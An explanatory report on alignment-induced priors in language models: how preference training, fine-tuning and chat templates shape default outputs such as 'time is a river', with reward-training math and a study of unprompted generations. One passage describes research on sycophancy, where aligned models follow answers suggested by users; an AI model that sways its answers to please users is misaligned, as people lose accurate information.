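# Alignment-induced priors: what aligned language models favour when no instruction asks for it

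## What is an alignment-induced prior?

An alignment-induced prior is a tendency in a language model's writing that comes from the training meant to make the model helpful and safe, and that shows up when nothing in the prompt calls for it. A chat model asked for a metaphor about time, for example, will very often write that time is a river, though the request doesn't favour any image. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and collected 50 answers from each. The answers fell into two visible groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

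So something in those models favours rivers. Counting rivers can't show whether alignment training put it there, which is a harder question.

### How a language model writes, and how developers train it

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce writing, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation y after a prompt x is therefore a product:

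p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A model has a distribution over answers to a prompt, and each reply is a single sample from it. Finding out what a model favours therefore requires many samples.

Sampling settings also affect which outputs appear. The sampling temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5 these become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and a temperature of 0 always takes the most likely token. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project that built collections of machine-written English and Czech, used both of these settings for every model. A model that gives "river" 51 per cent and "thief" 49 per cent will write "river" about half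 the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. Many researchers also apply a top-p cut, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, so a low temperature does not explain how often rivers appeared in their results, although the top-p cut slightly inflates the share of popular images.

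Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and isn't particularly inclined to follow requests. In this report, alignment training means all later training meant to make the model helpful, safe and responsive to instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with desired answers. Preference optimisation then pushes the model towards answers that people or other models judged better than the alternatives. Some developers use a separate reward model to score answers; others train directly on the ranked pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones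 more likely. For some recent open models, the last stage rewards verifiably correct answers (Fortier, Chen and West, *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026). A model that has gone through such stages is an aligned model.

Alignment training also introduces a chat template, a fixed set of markers that identify which text belongs to the system, the user and the assistant. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical input into three parts: the markers that open the user's turn, the user's query, and the markers that close the turn and begin the assistant's. People who use a chat product type only the query.

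### The definition

In statistics, a prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. A prompt works a bit like evidence. The more it specifies, the less the output depends on the model's default, which is whatever the model most often does on a point the prompt leaves open. For example, "Write a metaphor about time" leaves the image to the model's default, while "Write a metaphor comparing time to a thief" specifies it.

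A default can have any cause. English speakers compared time to a river long before anyone built a chatbot, and a model could easily pick up the comparison from pretraining alone. The alignment-induced prior is something narrower: it is the part of the default distribution that alignment training has changed, on points that no instruction settles. Take a trait T (say, "the answer uses a river") and a prompt x that is silent about T. Then the quantity of interest is

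shift in T = P(T | x) in the aligned model − P(T | x′) in the base model

where x′ puts the same request in a form that a base model can handle.

Suppose an aligned model writes "river" in 80 per cent of its answers. If its base model also does so 80 per cent of the time, alignment training has not changed the rate, however monotonous the answers look. If the base model's figure is 30 per cent, only the increase of 50 percentage points is alignment-induced. Alignment training may also make some kinds of answer rarer than they were in the base model. These decreases are part of the prior too, but they are harder to notice because nobody sees the missing answers.

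### Four degrees of missing instruction

Researchers say that a model acts "without explicit instructions" in at least four rather different situations.

| What the model receives | Example | What the input leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An empty or punctuation-only input | nothing, or a lone punctuation mark | everything, including language and genre |
| A neutral seed without a chat template | "Actually," | topic and task |
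| A chat template with no request | the markers that open a user's turn | what the user wants |
| An open-ended request silent on the trait | "Write a metaphor about time" | the trait under study, here the image |

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) presents a method for recovering what fine-tuning has put into a model. The method starts generation from the empty string or from a fragment such as "The", "In", "A" or "It", where a base model is about as uncertain as it ever gets because thousands of continuations are roughly equally likely. A small effect of later training can decide what comes next there, though it would hardly matter where the base model strongly favoured one continuation. The "finetuning prior" is closely related to the alignment-induced prior but broader, because people also fine-tune models for many purposes unrelated to alignment.

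A neutral seed gives the model slightly more context. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 short openings in six styles, including "Let's break this down." and "I want to talk about something.", and fed them to sixteen models without a chat template. Near-unconstrained generation is sampling of this kind, from a short seed with no topic and no template. Six of the 36 seeds consist only of punctuation, so the study also covers the top row of the table. No seed is perfectly neutral, and openings in the style of "This article presents," drew more medicine and biology than the other styles did. The study measures the models' defaults but doesn't show how much of each default alignment training produced, because all sixteen are instruction-tuned or reasoning models and there is no base model for comparison.

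Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct no request, only the template markers that open the user's turn. The model continues text like any other language model, and a user's message normally follows those markers, so the model wrote one itself. In a milder version, Kwon and Zou put a neutral seed, "Let's think step by step.", inside the template. Models often replied with a short question about what the user would like to think through. The template turns these words from the beginning of a document into something a person has said to an assistant and wants help with.

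Most people encounter these priors through open-ended requests, which are uninstructed only in some respects. "Write a metaphor about time" specifies the task and the subject but not the image, so it is uninstructed only for the image. Jiang and colleagues call a query open-ended if it admits a wide range of plausible answers with no single correct one, but such a query can still ask for the trait under study. One of their queries asks for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two models from different companies both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Because the prompt included "bold" but not "Elevate", only "Elevate" is evidence of a default.

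Evidence from one row of the table does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a model that drifts into computer code after an empty input may write no code when someone asks for a poem.

### Why a chat template is itself a cue

The chat template's markers contain no instruction, but they change the output a great deal. Kwon and Zou repeated the request for a metaphor about time with fourteen models, 50 answers each, once with the template and once without. With the template, most answers again called time a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

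A likely reason is that developers typically introduce the template and its special tokens only after pretraining, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Those tokens therefore appear in training almost exclusively next to the kind of text that alignment training uses. When they appear in the input, the most likely continuation is more text of that kind. Barbero and colleagues used this to extract near-copies of training examples from a model by sending it a bare template.

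The special tokens alone don't explain the effect, though. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models on the same instruction in four formats, which were the full template, a fake template with meaningless markers in place of the real ones, plain-text labels for user and assistant, and the instruction alone. If the learned tokens were the only cause, the fake template should have restored variety, but it increased it only modestly. The plain labels did somewhat better, but variety stayed well below what the bare instruction gave. The layout of a conversation seems to be enough to trigger the assistant's habits, whatever symbols mark it out.

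Across five models and nine tasks, Yun and colleagues report that the bare instruction gave more diverse output than the full template in 41 of 45 comparisons. They also asked one model 1,024 times for a random news item. The bare instruction produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other topics, but with the full template the great majority were science news.

Removing the template does not restore the base model, because the weights stay the same. Comparing the rivers an aligned model favours under the template with the mirrors and shadows it favours outside it shows how strongly the template steers that model. Finding out what alignment training changed requires a model that has not had the training. Any claim about a model's prior should also name the format, because an aligned model's defaults are noticeably different inside and outside the template.

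### Two meanings of "alignment prior"

Another term in the literature differs from this one by a single word, and at least one paper conflates the two.

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, writes that alignment-induced priors create lasting biases in what a model produces, "even in the absence of explicit task instructions". Shigemura presents this as a finding of earlier work and cites one paper for it. The reference list gives that paper's title as "Alignment Prior and Discourse Bias in Pre-trained Language Models" and has a placeholder in place of author names. The preprint number in the same entry belongs to a real paper with a different title, *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026).

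For Tice and colleagues, a base model's "alignment prior" is how likely it is to behave in an aligned or a misaligned way once a prompt has cast it as some character, such as an AI assistant. Pretraining data, particularly its descriptions of AI systems, shapes this prior before any alignment training. In their term, "alignment" refers to whether the model acts in line with human intentions, whereas in "alignment-induced prior" it refers to the training that causes the prior.

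So the citation does not support the claim, and in one respect it suggests the opposite. Tice and colleagues mainly found that tendencies from pretraining survive alignment training, whereas Shigemura needs a paper showing that alignment training creates tendencies of its own. Tice and colleagues also did not test models without task instructions, since each of their main test questions describes a scenario and offers two actions to choose between.

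The mix-up appears in Shigemura's text as well as the reference list. The introduction describes discourse tendencies in pretraining corpora that persist after fine-tuning, which is close to what Tice and colleagues mean, and cites three papers on training with human or AI feedback as support. The next sentence credits this work with identifying "alignment-induced generation bias", so a reader could understandably conclude that the two ideas are the same.

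The claim may still be true despite the bad reference, but it needs evidence from another source. Shigemura's own study cannot provide that evidence because it examines three commercial assistants and no base model.

### What it takes to attribute a trait to alignment

Suppose a researcher counts the rivers in a model's outputs and gets 80 per cent. To attribute any of that to alignment training, she needs a prompt that does not ask for the trait and a base model that has had a fair chance to show it, which is the hardest condition to meet. Preferably, she also has evidence from the training stages in between.

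Giving a base model and an instruction-tuned model the same prompt is not a fair way to compare them, because they may end up doing different tasks. A base model given the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" may continue with a list of further classroom exercises, because it learned only to continue text. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, base models given the opening of a text continued it, while instruction-tuned models tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it until a system prompt told them to continue.

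Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of training stages for this reason and tested them separately, in three formats. One was a plain lead-in such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Another placed three well-known metaphors before the sentence to be completed. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the lead-in, as an assistant might. It is not obvious which format is fair. With the plain lead-in, stray and half-relevant continuations can be counted as variety, in which case part of the loss attributed to alignment training is actually a gain in relevance. The other two formats reduce the strays, but the well-known metaphors encourage another of the same kind, and the greeting encourages an assistant-like answer. Fortier and colleagues found that the variety of the base models' answers depended heavily on the format, so a single base-model figure deserves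 little trust.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that base models given worked examples and rough hints about the content of the answer produced responses as similar to aligned models' responses as those are to one another. The paper concludes that alignment training captures useful behaviour that base models already had and does not extend it. That may well be right, and it is compatible with a large alignment-induced prior. A prior concerns what a model does by default, and a base model's ability to write like an assistant after examples and hints does not show that it would do so without them. Hints are a particular problem because they can give away the trait the researcher wants to measure.

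Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly put instruction-like and other targeted data into earlier stages of training. A recent model labelled "base" may therefore already have learned some of what alignment training would teach, and comparing an aligned model with it will tend to understate the shift that alignment training causes.

Even a clear difference between a base model and its aligned version can have more than one explanation. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined seven biases in which a cue in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, sways the model's answer. Base models almost never followed such cues, which suggests that alignment training caused the bias in aligned models. But the paper acknowledges that training may have changed how models use context in general. Similarly,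 alignment training could have made the river image in particular more likely, or it could have taught the model to give the most conventional answer to any request. Both would count as alignment-induced under the definition above, but they would call for different remedies.

If a developer releases checkpoints from after SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, a researcher can give each the same prompt and see at which stage the trait appears or grows. These checkpoints all share a chat template, so finding a fair prompt format is a problem only when comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint. The comparison shows when the trait changed but not what in that stage caused it, because each stage alters many things at once.

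Researchers can go further with an intervention, in which they train two copies of a model that differ only in a chosen part of the data and compare what the copies write. Tice and colleagues did this with pretraining data about AI. To study alignment-induced priors, researchers have to change the alignment data and keep the base model the same. Fortier and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding chosen metaphors to an SFT dataset.

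## How does training produce preferences that no prompt asks for?

The data used to train a chat model rarely include an instruction to prefer river metaphors for time. But when a rater compares two metaphors and picks the one she likes better, her choice affects later answers, because developers turn such choices into a score and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any trait that tends to accompany a high score also becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted it. A short formula gives the size of this effect for an idealised version of reward training.

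### The optimum of reward training

To build the score, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

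The share of raters who prefer the first answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Raters split evenly if the gap is zero, and about 62 per cent prefer the first answer if its reward is 0.5 higher.

Training could simply maximise the average reward, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best model by that standard writes nothing except the highest-scoring text. This happens even with a flawless reward model. If "time is a river" scores slightly above every other metaphor, a perfect optimiser will never write another one. The usual recipe therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximises

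average reward − β · KL(aligned ‖ base)

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of log aligned(y | x) − log base(y | x) over the answers that the aligned model writes. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution. The number β sets the price of departing from the base model. The distribution that maximises the whole expression is

aligned(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

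Here base(y | x) is the probability of the answer before reward training, and exp(r(x, y)/β) is the factor by which the reward raises or lowers it. Z(x) is the sum of base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes only a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the model and the distribution in the formula. Training cannot change the first term, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the model matches that distribution exactly.

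Rejection sampling gives the same result and is easier to picture. It draws an answer from the base model, keeps it with a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept answers follow the aligned distribution. So ideal reward training reweights answers that the base model could already produce, and an answer that had probability zero before training still has probability zero afterward.

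"Base" in this formula often refers to the model after SFT, since developers usually start reward training from that model. The formula then covers only what changes after SFT, so a comparison with the pretrained model has to account for SFT separately.

Taking logarithms gives a measure of the change for a single answer:

log (aligned(y | x) / base(y | x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

A positive log-ratio means that training made the answer more likely. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The difference between their log-ratios is then their reward gap divided by β. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute the log-ratio, for a whole answer or token by token. This works however the model was trained, but the result can be read as a reward only if training came close to the optimum.

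The same algebra applies to a trait T, such as the use of a river. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers, so

P(T | x) in the aligned model = P(T | x) in the base model · (average of exp(r/β) over base answers with T) / Z(x)

A trait becomes more common whenever the base answers that have it have a higher average exp(r/β) than base answers in general. This can happen even if the reward model is not sensitive to the trait itself. For example, if river metaphors tend to appear in smoother sentences and smooth sentences score well, river metaphors will become more common.

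### Which model is the prior?

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, in which the base model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior. This vocabulary can cause confusion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the same reading and treats the penalty as setting the strength of the evidence, so a strong penalty gives a small update.

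The aligned model is a posterior with respect to its training. It then serves as the prior, or starting point, for responding to whatever a user types next. The alignment-induced prior is the part of this starting point that alignment training changed.

### Small preferences, large odds

Suppose that two metaphors are equally likely under the base model, that raters prefer one of them 62 per cent of the time, giving it a reward 0.5 higher, and that β is 0.1. The reward gap divided by β is 5, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred metaphor by e⁵, or about 148. Its share rises from 50 per cent to more than 99.

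The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement, again with two answers that start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer answer A | Reward gap | Share of A after training, β = 1 | Share of A after training, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 62% | 0.50 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | over 99.99% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, and developers often rescale their rewards, so a β of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in every project. Even so, a strong default requires little agreement among raters. If the base model writes "river" in 30 per cent of its answers, a reward gap of about 0.22 in favour of river answers raises that share to 80 per cent with β at 0.1. That gap corresponds to raters favouring rivers by roughly 56 to 44, a preference most of them would probably not notice in themselves.

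Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask when the trained model would reproduce the split among raters. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the recipe described above.) They assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum. Without a penalty, a 51 to 49 split among raters then becomes 100 to 0 in the trained model. With the penalty, they find that the model matches the raters when β is 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real language model does. A perfect reward model would not fix the mismatch, and neither would replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family.

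They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority view has almost no effect on the model's answers. It happens when the reference model already puts nearly all its probability on one of two answers. If the reference model favours A by 99 to 1, raters favour B by 60 to 40, and β is 1, the trained model still writes A about 98.5 per cent of the time.

This is a problem for anyone who wants the model to reflect its raters, but it isn't an alignment-induced prior. In the example, the model already preferred A, and training slightly reduced that preference. "Collapse" here means that training failed to correct an imbalance.

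Xiao and colleagues found such imbalances in practice. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token. That makes the finding harder to apply to traits. A paragraph about rivers and one about weavers can differ enormously in probability even if the model is equally likely to write about either, since each image can appear in countless paragraphs.

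*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws two conclusions about variety from the same optimum. First, differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With a β of 0.001, which the paper gives as an example of weak regularisation, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. Second, answers with equal rewards, which are common when training only checks whether a solution is correct, keep the ratio they had under the reference model, so lowering β does not make the rare ones more likely relative to the others.

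Their result holds under specific conditions, chiefly weak regularisation or equal rewards, and does not imply that every use of a KL penalty produces a single answer. Under those conditions, a better optimiser would not restore variety, because the optimal distribution is itself narrow. Their remedy is to change the rewards so that rare good answers end up as likely as common ones.

Other papers appear to contradict this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the pursuit of average reward and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. Most of the disagreement is about wording. The first paper's proof shows that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the trained model does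 too. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance meets that condition but almost certainly won't appear in fifty samples. As for the cause of collapse, the reward pulls the model towards a single answer and the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, so the variety of the trained model's answers depends on β and on how varied the reference model's answers were.

Real training also departs from the formula. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. Some recent recipes drop the penalty altogether, including the reinforcement learning stage of the open Olmo 3 models, which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied in *Where does output diversity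 collapse in post-training?*. Taken literally, the theory implies that training without a penalty would leave only the top-scoring answers. Yet versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept about 93 per cent of the base model's semantic variety on average. Training evidently stopped far short of that endpoint, so the formula is better at predicting which way training pushes a model than where a particular model ends up.

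### When raters favour familiar text

None of this explains why rivers, in particular, should score well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a general reason, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. The paper uses the base model's own log-probability as a measure of how conventional an answer is, and splits the reward into parts:

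r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log base(y | x) + ε(x)

The first part is how good the answer really is. The number α says how much raters favour typical text beyond that, and ε(x) is noise that affects all answers to a prompt equally. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

aligned(y | x) ∝ base(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities are given by the base distribution raised to the power γ. For example, suppose the base model gives three equally good metaphors probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3 (as when α is 0.2 and β is 0.1). The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

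This is the same operation as lowering the sampling temperature, but applied to whole answers and built into the weights. It also fills a gap in GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis. When answers earn equal rewards, training preserves the ratios between their probabilities in the base model. But if raters lean towards typical text, equally good answers no longer receive equal rewards, and those ratios grow more lopsided.

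The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and finds that the answer to which a base model assigns the higher probability also tends to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α is 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality raises by 42 to 47 per cent the odds that raters judge an answer more helpful. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjustment for differences in correctness, the estimates of α fall to between 0.46 and 0.49.

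That is decent evidence that helpfulness ratings correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to clear prose. If so, part of the estimated α belongs in r_true, because raters are rightly rewarding good writing. The size of the estimate is also hard to use, because the paper fits α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula for γ needs the log-probability of the whole answer. Inserting an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7, but that result would mean very little because the two log-probabilities are on different scales.

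The paper also reports how often base models assign a higher probability to the preferred answer in four preference datasets. The five models tested do so between 51.6 and 61.7 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. This comparison doesn't control for answer quality, and GPT-4 rather than people made the judgements in one of the datasets, so it is weak evidence of a human bias.

A bias towards familiar text can also come from language models that act as judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that these models seem to prefer their own writing because they favour text that they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Developers who replace human raters with a model may therefore still get typicality bias. The paper's own main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely shifts its taste as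 a judge towards such writing.

Typicality bias by itself can only exaggerate the base model's existing preferences. With any γ above 1, the answer that ranked first stays first and the others become less likely relative to it. If an aligned model favours something its base model seldom wrote, either raters valued it for a reason other than typicality or the change came from a different stage of training.

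### Narrowing without any reward

That other stage may be SFT, which can narrow a model's answers without rewards or raters. SFT trains the model to make the example answers in its dataset as probable as possible, so with enough capacity and training, the model reproduces their distribution. If 80 per cent of the dataset's metaphors about time mention rivers, a perfectly trained model will mention rivers in 80 per cent of its own, whatever the base model did. Unlike reward training with a penalty, plain SFT has no term that ties the model to its starting point. The base model's distribution survives only to the extent that training stops early or the examples don't cover a topic.

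Training datasets leave out most topics, so the model has to generalise from answers on other subjects. If those answers share a tone and a structure and tend to use safe images, the model can learn these patterns and apply them to requests that the dataset never included.

Many developers now fine-tune models on answers written by other language models, and a model trained this way can inherit its teachers' defaults. Karouzos and colleagues link this practice to a loss of variety in Olmo 3. Its Think models went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, and lost an average of 62 per cent of the base model's semantic variety at that stage, before any preference optimisation. The Instruct models learned from a broader mix of sources and were 38 per cent below the base model after SFT.

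The comparison supports the idea that training on uniform examples makes a model's outputs more uniform, but other factors may have contributed to the difference. The Instruct line began from the Think model after SFT, so its smaller loss of variety is a partial recovery, and retraining a model that has lost variety might restore some of it whatever the data. The two datasets differ in content and format as well as in the number of teachers.

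SFT need not narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents fine-tuning as a cure for answers that vary too little and for answers that vary too much. One would expect both effects if SFT pulls the variety of a model's answers towards that of its training examples, which can be more or less varied than the answers the model already gives.

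### The assistant as a character

The explanations so far treat training as a change in the probability of answers. A rival account starts from the characters who might give those answers. Pretraining text has an enormous number of authors and speakers, and to predict it well, a model has to work out what kind of person is writing. *The persona selection model* (Marks et al., 2026) argues that a language model therefore learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, selecting the assistant also selects its habits, including habits that nobody rewarded.

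This account is compatible with the KL formula. Imagine a base model's answers come from a mixture of two characters, a helpful expert weighted at 10 per cent and a forum poster weighted at 90 per cent. During training on practical questions, the expert's answers score better, and the average of exp(r/β) is 148 times as high for the expert as for the poster. Multiplying the weights by these averages and rescaling gives the expert a weight of about 94 per cent.

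Suppose someone now asks for a metaphor about time. The expert would write about a river in 70 per cent of answers and the poster in 20 per cent, and we assume the new weights carry over to this request. Before training, the model would have written about rivers in 25 per cent of its answers (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). After training, it does so in about 67 per cent. Rivers became more common because they are typical of the character that training selected, even though no rater compared metaphors and rivers were not typical of the base model as a whole.

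The numbers are invented, and the example depends on the new weights carrying over from practical questions to metaphors. The KL formula doesn't determine whether they do, because it applies to each prompt separately. According to the persona account, which is mainly about this step, many different prompts share the network's representation of "who is writing", so a change made on one kind of prompt affects the others.

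Lu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *The Assistant Axis* that such a shared representation exists. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it played many different characters, and looked for the directions in which the activations varied most. In several models, the leading direction tracked how close the character was to the default assistant. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to identify as someone or something else, and pushing hard often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Base models already had a similar direction, which promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

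The change in style matters most here because it suggests that a model's way of writing changes with the character. The experiments don't show that any particular default, such as the river, depends on the axis. To test that, someone would have to move a model along the axis and count how often rivers appear in its output.

Unlike the typicality account, the persona account is easy to fit to almost any result after the fact, since one can always say that the assistant is the sort of character who likes rivers. It becomes testable only when researchers specify the character's habits in advance, for instance by asking a base model to write as a helpful expert and recording what it favours. Pretraining text matters here too, because the alignment prior that Tice and colleagues describe is in effect a base model's expectation of how an AI character behaves.

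### Traces inside the model

Fine-tuning can also leave traces of its data in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated text through models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and computed the difference in activations. The differences on just the first few tokens contained information about the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added those differences to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content.

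In such a model, fine-tuning has added something like a constant push towards the subject of its training data, even when the text is about something else. This would be a direct way for training to produce an unprompted preference. But Minder and colleagues suspect that these narrowly trained models were overfitted, because mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data largely removed the effect. Alignment training covers a far wider range of subjects. It may still leave a push towards whatever its examples have in common, such as their format or tone, but the experiments on narrow training do not establish how strong that push is.

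Different alignment methods also change models in different ways. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six preference methods and tested how easily a linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers using the models' activations. KTO and GRPO made the distinction easier to detect. DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three model families, while PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, and SimPO left it about the same.

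These are changes in how a model represents preferences, so they don't directly show changes in what it writes by default. The study's "base" models were already instruction-tuned, so the results apply to further training of an existing assistant. The results are still a reason not to assume that all alignment methods produce unprompted preferences by the same internal route. Sinha and colleagues also mention earlier work that found chat fine-tuning creates internal features tied to the tokens of the chat template. Such features would help explain why an empty template can bring out an assistant's habits.

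### Prompts unlike the training prompts

The accounts differ most over prompts that look nothing like the training data, such as the opening line of a medieval sailor's diary given to an aligned model without a chat template.

The KL formula alone doesn't predict how an aligned model will write a diary, because training optimised the reward on its own prompts and the effect on a diary depends on how the network generalises. If we assume that sharpening spreads to all kinds of text, typicality bias predicts that the aligned model will write the sort of diary its base model was already most likely to write, with less variation between attempts. The text should become more conventional as a diary, with no particular drift towards an assistant's manner.

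If the persona account is right, the assistant's habits should show more when an assistant is a plausible author of the text. A detailed opening in a sailor's voice suggests a different author, so those habits should mostly fade. A vague opening such as "Let's think about this" could plausibly come from an assistant, so its explanatory tone and tidy structure should appear even though nobody has asked a question. Traits should also change together. If further training on medical questions makes the model more cautious, its stories and diaries should pick up other habits of cautious people, including some that are not typical of those genres.

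If fine-tuning biases the model the same way in every context, the subject or format of the training data should show up in the diary more or less regardless of who seems to be writing. This should be easiest to see in the first few words, before there is much text to influence what follows.

The template experiments by Kwon and Zou and by Yun and colleagues fit the persona account fairly well, since the layout of a conversation implies that an assistant is about to speak. They also fit the simpler explanation that the model has only learned which text tends to follow that layout, with no character involved. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a prompt that implies an assistant without looking like a chat, such as a passage in a novel where a helpful machine is about to speak. If the habits appear there too, the layout cannot be the whole explanation.

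## What do models write when they are given almost no prompt?

An opening such as "Actually," doesn't call for any particular subject, so a subject that keeps coming up after it is a default of the model. Kwon and Zou collected continuations of such openings from sixteen models in four families: GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. The models range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and all have openly available weights. With a commercial service, the company may edit the output or add a hidden system prompt, which would make the input less empty than it looks.

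### Sixteen models, 256,000 texts

Each model wrote 16,000 texts, each continuing one of the 36 neutral seeds, picked at random. The models wrote without a chat template, for up to 4,096 tokens per text, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Some texts got stuck repeating a phrase, usually until they hit the length limit, so the researchers cut them where the repetition began. GPT-OSS-120B, itself one of the sixteen models, then gave every text a broad category such as mathematics and a narrower one such as topology, without a fixed list to choose from. The researchers dropped the 3.8 per cent of texts that it could not place.

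The texts covered a wide range of subjects, with at least 50 texts in each of 123 categories, including law, cooking and archaeology. But the model families differed a good deal in how often they wrote about each subject.

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
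| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1 per cent of the time and mathematics 24.6 per cent. No other family favoured any subject nearly as strongly. Llama's largest category was literature, at 9.1 per cent. DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the other families did, but only in about one text in 22. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training included a lot of exam data.

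Some of the mathematics could come from the seeds, since people often use "Let's think step by step." to make a model solve a problem. But mathematics and programming also ranked near the top after conversational openings such as "Actually," and lone punctuation marks, so the seeds can't explain all of it.

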